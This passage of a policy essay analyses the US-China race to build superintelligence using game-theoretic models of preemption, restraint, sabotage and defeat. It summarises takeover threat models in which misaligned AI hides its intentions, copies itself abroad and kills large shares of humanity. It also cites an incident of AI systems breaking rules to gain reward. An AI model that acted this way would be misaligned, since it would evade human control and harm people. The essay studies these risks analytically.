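The cancellation is exact only if the rival would deploy anyway and its AI would be just as likely to escape. Tan states this assumption when he writes that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. But he also assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer people spend on safety research, with π rising towards 1. If one state's waiting leads the other to deploy later, it does reduce the risk.

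Suppose that four years of safety research produce the 0.8 chance of alignment used above. By Tan's formula for learning, a fifth year would raise it to about 0.87. If a state's restraint led its rival to take that extra year, the chance of disaster would fall from 20% to about 13%, even if the state then lost the race for certain. The preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to about 2.1 if disaster costs 10, and to about 9.5 if it costs 100. In general, the threshold becomes

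(I + D × reduction in risk) / π

when the follower gets nothing. With D at 100, a reduction of a single percentage point is enough to double it.

Tan himself gives a reason to think a rival really would take longer. If reliable monitoring shows a leader that its rival cannot deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to stop worrying about preemption and deploy only above the survival threshold. A state that verifiably stopped would put its rival in the leader's position. Tan also warns that monitoring could backfire near the end, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

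Restraint would also help if the loser's AI could cause a disaster, a possibility raised in the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If each of two projects had an independent 20% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one losing control would be 36% if both ran and 20% if only one did. This applies only if the first superintelligence could not reliably prevent or defeat a second.

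Besides leading or following, a state could sabotage its rival's project, as under mutual assured AI malfunction. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to do so. In the single-round version of Root's model of the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

The harm from a disaster also stops cancelling out if more of it falls on the leader. To do this, Tan proposes making developers post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. In his model, the penalty would have to be twice D to make a developer as cautious as someone who cared about both sides equally. He acknowledges that nobody could post that much, and it is unclear who would collect it from a superpower. But some disasters might harm the leader more even without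 a law. With D at 100, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 3.75 if a rogue AI did 10% more damage to the country that built it.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters that fall short of extinction, will not slow the race, because governments would mainly learn from them that D is larger than they had thought. That seems too strong. Governments could also learn that π is smaller, and π, unlike D, does not cancel out of the preemption threshold. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 2.5, because the leader would be less likely to get a working AGI. A government that learned its own system would probably fail would therefore have less reason to continue than one that learned only how terrible a failure would be.

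### Rivals who respond to each other

Many arguments for racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*, but illustrate it with a game in which a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races and 0 if only its rival does. If we add a shared disaster that lowers a state's score by more than 1 in every outcome where somebody races, a state whose rival holds back does better to hold back too.

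The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues works the same way. In it, A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, c is the shared loss from accelerating, and x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances. With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

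| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the normal pace | 60 | 36 − c |
| Country accelerates | 84 − c | 60 − c |

The right-hand column contains Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, the country gains 24 by accelerating too, whatever the value of c. But in the left-hand column, the country pays c only if it accelerates, so it should keep to the normal pace if c is more than 24. In symbols, the last section's condition for stable restraint is

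c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Mutual acceleration remains stable too, however large c is, so a terrible enough disaster makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the worse the disaster, the less the two sides need to trust each other. With these numbers, a country should keep to the normal pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 24/c. That is 48% if c is 50, but only 10% if c is 240. (This calculation is an addition to the RAND study.)

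Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his game the race is under way and the opponent is accelerating by default. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open which game the United States and China are in. Rendall and colleagues found little sign that China is racing for superintelligence. If they are right, and Washington assumes it is in Tan's game, it would be treating China's decision to race as settled when US behaviour could still influence it.

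The RAND model may even understate the case for restraint, because its cost, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might increase the risk. Suppose c were 50 with one country accelerating and 80 with two. A country whose rival accelerates would then get −14 by keeping to the normal pace and −20 by accelerating too, so it would do better to hold back.

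In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that a single deployment decides the outcome. In their model, risk arises only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. A leader that is level with safety knowledge can therefore avoid the risk by slowing to that speed, at least until its rival catches up.

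If the leader's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, slowing down costs it α(1 − g) in profit growth. When the hazard from racing (roughly, the chance of disaster per unit of time) is greater than this, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is possible at a lower hazard, because each company also benefits when its rival slows down. If a rival's progress reduces a company's profits at a rate β, slowing together costs the company only (α − β)(1 − g).

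If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at 50% of full speed, the companies can't sustain restraint when the hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 they might race or hold back, and above 1 they won't race forever. If safety research moves at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company gives up less progress by waiting for it.

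However, the leader may race forever despite a high hazard, even in the cooperative equilibrium, if capabilities are already so far ahead of safety knowledge that waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. In this model, no lead lets one company shut the other out permanently. The model suits a race in which each system is somewhat better and riskier than the last, while Tan's game suits a race that a single leap would settle, such as an intelligence recursion at full speed.

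Even when both sides would rather stop, each has to notice that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that cannot restart once they stop. At some point, further progress is no longer worth the risk even to a company whose rival has already stopped. If each company can immediately see what the other does, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

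Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Tan's premise that the rival will deploy regardless amounts to zero trust. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is intermediate, some improvements can make things worse because each company is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

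Some evidence suggests that the people running AI companies see the problem as one of trust. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Both men were talking about companies, and neither speaks for a government.

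### When each side thinks the other more careless

Tan's basic game gives both sides' AIs the same chance of being aligned. If a state believes that its own would be safer, the cost of disaster no longer cancels, and it now pushes the state to go faster. With nothing for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value a state places on saving everyone, itself included, from its rival's carelessness.

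Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 70%. If the loss from disaster is 5, the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. If the loss is 10, the threshold is zero, so the government would deploy an AGI with no other value just to keep its rival from deploying one. Above 10, it would accept a further loss to prevent that. The governments most afraid of disaster would then race the hardest. If each government thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than the other's, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

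Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to companies he distrusted.

The same formula can also favour restraint. A government that gave its own AGI a 70% chance of alignment and its rival's 80% would have a preemption threshold of about 2.9 if it counted disaster as a loss of 10, and about 15.7 if it counted it as a loss of 100. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only when a state considers the two projects equally safe, which few governments are likely to do. A shared disaster will therefore usually affect a state's decision, but whether it encourages or discourages preemption depends on which side the state trusts more.

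### Which government would be more careful

People disagree about whether a Chinese lead would make a loss of control more likely. One reason to doubt it is that the Communist Party is determined to keep power, which an AI that obeyed nobody would threaten. The Party can also intervene quickly in a company. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. Washington would find it harder to act so abruptly against a large company.

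China also shows signs of taking the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers are preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs notes in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Some may also read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

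Those who would expect a Chinese lead to be more dangerous can point to the same confidence in state control. A government that expects to be able to switch off any AI may see little need for precautions beforehand. Switching off an AI works if it stays in a known data centre and behaves badly while people are watching, but would not work on a superintelligence that had hidden its intentions or copied itself abroad. Chinese developers also promote models that anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, but no government can recall a model once it has spread.

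Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese AI companies are beginning to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they could start recursive self-improvement without understanding the risks.

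The American record is hardly reassuring to Beijing, though. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and declared that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, responded that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. These warnings did not stop either company, although it counts in America's favour that such people can speak publicly. A Chinese researcher with the same worries might have to raise them privately and hope that an official listened.

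None of this establishes which government would be more careful with a system neither has built. China probably has more power to stop a dangerous project, while American researchers seem more likely to recognise one and say so. Both advantages could disappear under pressure. The trailing side has more reason to cut corners, so if China took the lead, American laboratories might become more reckless than Chinese ones. Officials in either capital who feel sure that their side is ten points safer have little evidence for it. Yet in the invented example above, where a disaster counts as a loss of 10, that belief is enough to make any AGI seem worth rushing.

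A government that fears a careless rival could instead try to make the rival more careful. In the example where the government has an 80% chance of alignment and its rival has 70%, raising the rival's chance to 75% would halve the saviour premium. Smith wants to make China "properly scared" of AI, which might help if it led Chinese developers to take more precautions. But if it only convinced Beijing that a disaster would be terrible, and Beijing trusted its own engineers more than America's, Tan's formula implies that China would speed up.

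## What defeat and loss of control would each take away

The formulas in the last two sections assign a single value to defeat and a single value to disaster. But each term covers a wide range of outcomes, and a government's loss ratio depends on which outcomes it has in mind. An official who thinks of defeat as lost export markets and disaster as extinction will get an enormous ratio. One who thinks of defeat as foreign occupation and disaster as a few months of computer failures will get a negative ratio, and will race at any odds.

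### Degrees of defeat

The mildest defeat is a loss of markets and rank. The loser's companies rent foreign AI, its best researchers move abroad, and its diplomats carry less weight. Britain went through something similar after 1945, when it lost its empire and its place among the leading powers while most of its citizens became richer. (The next section asks whether defeat in an AI race could be prosperous too.)

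A foreign veto is worse. The loser keeps its government and laws, but the winner rules out certain policies. Washington might forbid Beijing to train advanced AI or threaten Taiwan, and Beijing might tell Washington to pull its forces out of Asia. Forced regime change is worse still. It would mean the end of Communist Party rule in China, or an American president and Congress who held office only with Beijing's approval.

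The worst outcomes of losing the race are permanent subjection and mass killing. Leopold Aschenbrenner describes both in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines a dictator whose robot police never mutiny and whose lie detectors find every dissenter, and he thinks mosquito-sized drones carrying poison might be able to kill everyone in an opposing nation. But he concedes that even a Chinese Communist Party armed with superintelligence might leave other countries alone. A later section covers how long a victor's rule would last.

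In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tries to define where a serious defeat begins. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Party has lost power entirely or if the country is no longer a great power. A rich and powerful China under another government would meet this definition, and so would a China that the Party still ruled but that had no more influence than Indonesia. Party leaders would presumably fear the first outcome more, while a patriotic citizen who disliked the Party might fear the second more.

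How far down this scale a loser falls depends partly on how much the winner would lose in a confrontation. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which makes success nearly certain with almost no losses. If the United States could certainly overthrow the Chinese government but would lose two cities doing so, its advantage would be decisive but not overwhelming, and it would probably settle for a veto. Even without nuclear retaliation, a confrontation could reduce the winner's trade and draw resources away from its industrial boom. But a winner that expected the loser to catch up one day would have a reason to weaken it first.

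### Whether the winner could dictate

Aschenbrenner expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming, and mainly compares it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the loser. Better sensors could find the loser's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every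 missile.

The Gulf War shows how lopsided a battle can be between armies a generation apart in technology. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped once it had driven the Iraqis out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a grimmer comparison, which likens a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Aztec state collapsed, and within a century most of the region's people had died, largely from diseases the Spaniards brought unintentionally. But better weapons explain only part of Hernán Cortés's victory, because he also had many thousands of local allies who wanted the Aztecs gone.

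Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any single weapon than about a state with far better AI fielding new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They do not think an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure a rival such as Russia. Delaney explains that international pressure normally gives a state some reason to keep its word, but a winner with a decisive advantage could ignore that pressure.

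In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that losing the race need not mean total defeat. He uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it cannot safely invade and has failed to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends on who cares more as well as on who is stronger.

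Fearon doubts that AI would provide either way around this, a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Missile defence would have to cope with weapons that change course unpredictably, and it couldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon also mentions a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior. He admits that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat all this, but he doesn't think such an AI is likely.

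Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People had trouble imagining viruses before modern medicine, yet germ warfare turned out to be a real danger. They compare humans who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas who wonder how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident, but it isn't a reason to expect that the winner could disarm a nuclear power. Much also depends on timing, because Fearon's countermeasures would take time to build and so would the winner's new weapons. Somebody would have to design the factories, run them and train an army to use what they made. A nuclear power looks fairly safe if it notices the danger a few years ahead, but much less safe with only a few months' warning.

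The lead might also be short. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and put the technology to better use. Critics of Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into an insurmountable gap. Delaney thinks a laggard could still keep up if it continued stealing models well into the recursion, although China might have too few chips to make full use of them.

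Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader. If the rival's espionage works, the rival keeps pace, and if it fails, the rival may attack. Successful theft would make defeat less severe but also give a second government an AI that might escape control.

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the case for restraint gets stronger. A nuclear threat works on a state because the state has cities and leaders to lose. A rogue AI might have neither, and might be running in the data centres of the country trying to deter it. (Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems acting for themselves.) Nuclear weapons could therefore make defeat much less severe but do little to limit the harm from disaster, which would raise the loss ratio. If superintelligence would instead overwhelm every army, an uncontrolled one would do so too, so both losses would be terrible and the ratio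 could be low.

### From fear of defeat to sabotage

Delaney breaks the theory behind mutual assured AI malfunction into three claims, using China and an American project as his example, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
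3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney's first figure covers both defeat and loss of control, because he counts the risk that an American AI will escape and disempower China as a reason for China to be afraid. His doubts about the first claim come from nuclear deterrence and Chinese scepticism that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

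On the second claim, he thinks China might fear retaliation or believe it can catch up. China might also never find the right moment, since AI improves gradually without crossing an obvious line, although China could begin with cyberattacks and escalate. On the third, he expects Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But hawks might prevail in Washington, or developers might move into hardened underground data centres.

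Even if China were certain to expect near-total disempowerment, Delaney's other two figures would raise the total to only 36%. David Abecassis is more sceptical still in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects. A government that dreads defeat therefore can't count on sabotage to prevent it, and may prefer to race.

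Delaney separately considers whether mutual sabotage would be good. If it led to a negotiated slowdown, there would be more time to solve alignment than if the United States raced unopposed. But the two powers would have to share the future, whereas success in an unopposed race would leave the United States in charge. Suppose the slowdown raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%. Leaving aside the risk of war, an American should then prefer it if a shared future is worth more than 62.5% as much as an American-led one. A high enough risk of nuclear war would make the slowdown look worse even to someone happy to share.

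### Who would bear the defeat

Defeat can affect a government's leaders and its citizens very differently. Suppose the United States wins, removes the Communist Party from power and then leaves China alone. On a scale from 0 for disaster to 100 for victory, an ordinary Chinese citizen might give this outcome 80, for a loss ratio of 4. A Party leader who expected to die in prison might give it 10, for a ratio of about 0.11. With the threshold of 1.75 from the earlier example, the citizen would want China to yield, but the leader, who makes the decision, would want it to race.

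In the United States, by contrast, ordinary citizens may have more to lose than their leader. A president has to leave office within eight years and might retire comfortably after a mild defeat. Ordinary Americans would lose the power to vote their rulers out, which most Chinese citizens do not have. But a president who expected future generations to blame him for losing might still race harder than the voters wanted.

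Third countries such as Brazil and Vietnam can't win the race themselves. They can get an American win, a Chinese win or a disaster, so they would lose little from an agreement to slow down, except that any benefits the winner might share would arrive later. They may also be more vulnerable than the runner-up. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect the states that have them, but thinks AI could still help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China won, for example, Taiwan might lose its independence even if the United States lost only its rank.

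Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but little chance of building superintelligence first. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage the leaders in the race, because it cannot compete with them in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work.

### What victory could cost at home

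Winning could also take political power from the winner's own people. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI capable of defeating foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same power over their fellow citizens. In the United States, these might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the security establishment. The AI would make a coup much easier for any of them. A race would increase the danger because the builders would work quickly and secretly, with little public oversight.

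As a remedy, Katzke and Futerman consider an AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that a rushed project would manage to build one, or that any limits on such a powerful system would hold. Rendall and colleagues agree that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator. Fearon thinks that if AI really offered godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no safeguard would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them.

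This lowers the value of victory and so raises the loss ratio. Suppose a citizen scores defeat at 60 and victory at 100, a ratio of 1.5. If there is a 30% chance that victory will bring a dictatorship at home that is just as bad as defeat, the value of victory falls to 88 and the ratio rises to about 2.1, above the threshold of 1.75. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely such a dictatorship is, but even a moderate risk can change the decision. The people who expect to control the AI will see it differently, since they would gain the power that everyone else loses. In China, where the Party already has few checks on its power, ordinary citizens might notice less of a change. But whoever controlled the AI could do without the rest of the Party, which gives other senior officials a reason to be wary of victory too.

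### Forms of loss of control

Loss of control also comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity and duration into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control. It places 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and duration. That works for accidents, but it does little to help a government judge how much worse extinction is than survival without power.

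Some deviations have already happened. Rendall and colleagues cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published investigations of the incident in August 2026, so people could still work out what had gone wrong. Incidents like this are not disasters in the race models' sense, but they are evidence about how likely a disaster is. A limited loss of control could also do a country less harm than a serious defeat.

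In the more severe cases, people never regain control. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that humanity could end up both powerless and extinct, suddenly or gradually, and that this may be more likely than not. But people might also survive without power, under an AI that ignored them, looked after them or kept them captive. Some of these lives might be worse than extinction, as a later section discusses.

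Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on the difference in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he guesses that about half of the people then alive will die on average, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction. He breaks down the risk of extinction roughly as follows:

- **Industrial expansion (15%).** The AIs build so much that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart.
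- **Killing to gain or keep power (5%).** The AIs kill people because this makes the takeover easier or safer.
- **Deliberate harm (4%).** The AIs want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death.

Greenblatt does not expect extinction in most cases, because saving people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He sees about an 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about human survival, or that somebody else would pay them to preserve it. But he also sees a 20% chance that such a slight motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or competing with one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a small motive to save people and that it would be enough.

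A commenter who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. But even on his relatively hopeful figures, a takeover would kill about four billion people on average, far more than any war in history.

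### What the estimates measure

Published estimates of the danger, including those that Gunitsky lists, are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning had drawn more than 110 million views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers an older survey by the research group AI Impacts. The wording matters at least as much as the figures:

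| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Half said 5% or more |
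| Ryan Greenblatt | 2025 | Extinction, if misaligned AIs take over | About 25% |

Amodei's figure could cover a dictatorship or an engineered plague as well as a rogue AI. Greenblatt's figure looks the same but isn't comparable, because it applies only if the takeover has already happened. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also made a conditional forecast. Axios quotes him as expecting that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, control will be permanently lost, after which "most people could die".

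The critics in Scientific American object that the survey's wording promotes an exaggerated view of the danger. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and confirmed that views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely.

None of these figures can go directly into the race formulas as the risk of disaster. A government needs two numbers, the chance of losing control and the average harm if it does. Suppose it thinks the chance of losing control is 40%, and that a quarter of such cases end in extinction. Its estimate for extinction is then 10%. If it uses that 10% as the chance of disaster, but sets the harm at the average across all cases of lost control, including those in which people survive, it discounts for survival twice and understates the danger by a factor of four.

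The two numbers can also change independently. Evidence that AIs would probably spare people would reduce the expected harm from a takeover without making one less likely. Better methods of control could make a takeover less likely but no less harmful. But the numbers can also rise together. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to defeat every army would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, and that its builders would probably have developed it very fast, which would make an escape more likely.

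Katzke and Futerman also show how a decision can depend on how bad each outcome is, even when the chances are fixed. In their example, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

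Suppose that China's AI would also have a 10% chance of escaping. Holding back then means a 2% chance of disaster and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If victory is worth no more than the present situation, the United States should hold back as long as disaster is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Governments cannot learn from AI safety research whether disaster is that much worse. Abecassis notes that uncertainty about such high stakes could make leaders cautious, but could also lead them to assume the worst about their rivals and take risks they would normally refuse.

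### Where the two losses overlap

The two losses are most alike in the middle of their ranges. A state under permanent foreign rule and a humanity that survives without power have both lost the ability to decide their own future, but under foreign rule some people somewhere still have that ability. A ruler who expects to lose office or be killed may see the two losses as alike as early as the third row of this table. Only the last row has no equivalent in defeat, because the victor's own people survive.

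| Severity | Defeat | Loss of control | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Lost markets and rank | An accident that people contain | Large. Either could be the worse of the two |
| Partial loss of self-government | A foreign veto over some policies | AI systems that people regain control of only at great cost | Large, though the AI may harm every country |
| Fall of the government | Forced regime change | An AI displaces governments, and most people live | Nearly complete for rulers, partial for citizens |
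| Permanent powerlessness | Permanent subjection to the victor | Humanity survives without power | Large for the losers, but in defeat the victor's people keep their power |
| Mass death | The victor kills much of the losing population | A takeover kills a large share of humanity | Complete for those who die, but defeat spares the victor's people |
| Extinction | None | Everyone dies | None |

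## Whether a rival's AI would make the losing side rich

In the mildest kind of defeat, a country loses markets and rank while its people grow richer, as the British did after 1945. Some writers expect advanced AI to do the same on a much larger scale. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence that somebody controls would multiply the world's output enormously.
2. Even a small share of that output would be worth more than everything the loser has now.
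3. Sharing would cost the winner very little.
4. So the loser would be better off than it is today.

Suppose the world produces 100 units of output and one country produces 20 of them. If world output grows a hundredfold and the country's share falls to 1%, the country has 100 units, five times what it had before. In general, the losing country ends up richer if the growth multiple of world output times the country's new share exceeds its old share. A country whose share falls from 20% to 1% is richer only if world output grows more than twentyfold.

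Heads of AI companies have encouraged hopes of shared wealth. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites Dario Amodei's suggestion that all of humanity could live better than people in the richest countries do now, and Demis Hassabis's phrase "radical abundance". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person, but warn that nothing guarantees this wealth will be widely shared.

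### Drexler's "Paretotopian" proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case that abundance would weaken the motive to fight. He presented it in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 article of the same name. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a "Paretotopian" future, almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off.

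Drexler starts with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab 90% of the total. If it grows a thousandfold, even a 50% share would make an actor extremely rich, and the difference between 50% and 90% looks small from today's position. Trying to take 90% could also start a war that destroys everything, so it makes more sense to secure a decent share than to fight over a bigger one.

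This reasoning depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. But on that scale, moving from 50% to 90% of the total adds as much value after a thousandfold expansion as before it. Drexler recognises this problem in a footnote and replies that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. That seems right for personal spending. He also says that decision-makers must see the whole expansion as a single step. If the wealth arrived over decades and each side got used to it, every new doubling might again seem worth competing for.

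The choice of scale matters for the loss ratio. The table below applies a logarithmic scale to a country that has 20% of world output today and would have 60% after a victory. It assumes that the country considers disaster as bad as losing 99% of its present income. (The figures are invented, and a government that dreaded disaster more would have higher ratios throughout.)

| Growth in world output | Loser's share | Loser's income compared with today | Loss ratio |
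|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1% | Half | 1.0 |
| 100-fold | 1% | 5 times | 1.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 1% | 50 times | 2.1 |
| 100-fold | 5% | 25 times | 3.1 |
| 100-fold | 20% | 100 times | 8.4 |

With the threshold of 1.75 from the earlier example, a country that expected a 1% share would race if output grew a hundredfold and yield if it grew a thousandfold. But raising the loser's share from 1% to 5% does more to discourage racing than another tenfold increase in world output. Extra output adds equally to the value of winning and losing, so the winner's advantage stays the same, whereas a bigger share for the loser reduces it.

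Growth reduces the winner's advantage more if additional wealth loses value faster. On a second scale, today's income scores 0, unlimited wealth scores 1, and each doubling of income closes half of the remaining gap. With hundredfold growth and a 1% share, defeat scores 0.8 and victory 0.997. With thousandfold growth, they score 0.98 and 0.9997, and the winner's advantage falls by about nine-tenths. Drexler's conclusion needs something like this second scale.

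### How economists expect the gains to spread

Forecast gains for the next decade are far smaller than a hundredfold. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, projects that AI will raise world output by 1.3% to nearly 4% over ten years. The United States gains the most, up to 5.6%. China comes near the middle because manufacturing, which this kind of AI affects less than services, makes up more of its economy. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. Neither paper models superintelligence, so they offer little evidence of how large the gains could eventually be and are more useful for judging who would benefit first.

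In both papers' projections, the leaders pull ahead without making the others poorer. Cerutti and colleagues find that rich countries could gain up to twice as much as poor ones. If poor countries have only limited access to AI, the effect on American growth is more than three times the effect on theirs. In the OECD's model, countries that are slow to adopt AI benefit from cheaper imports but need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive.

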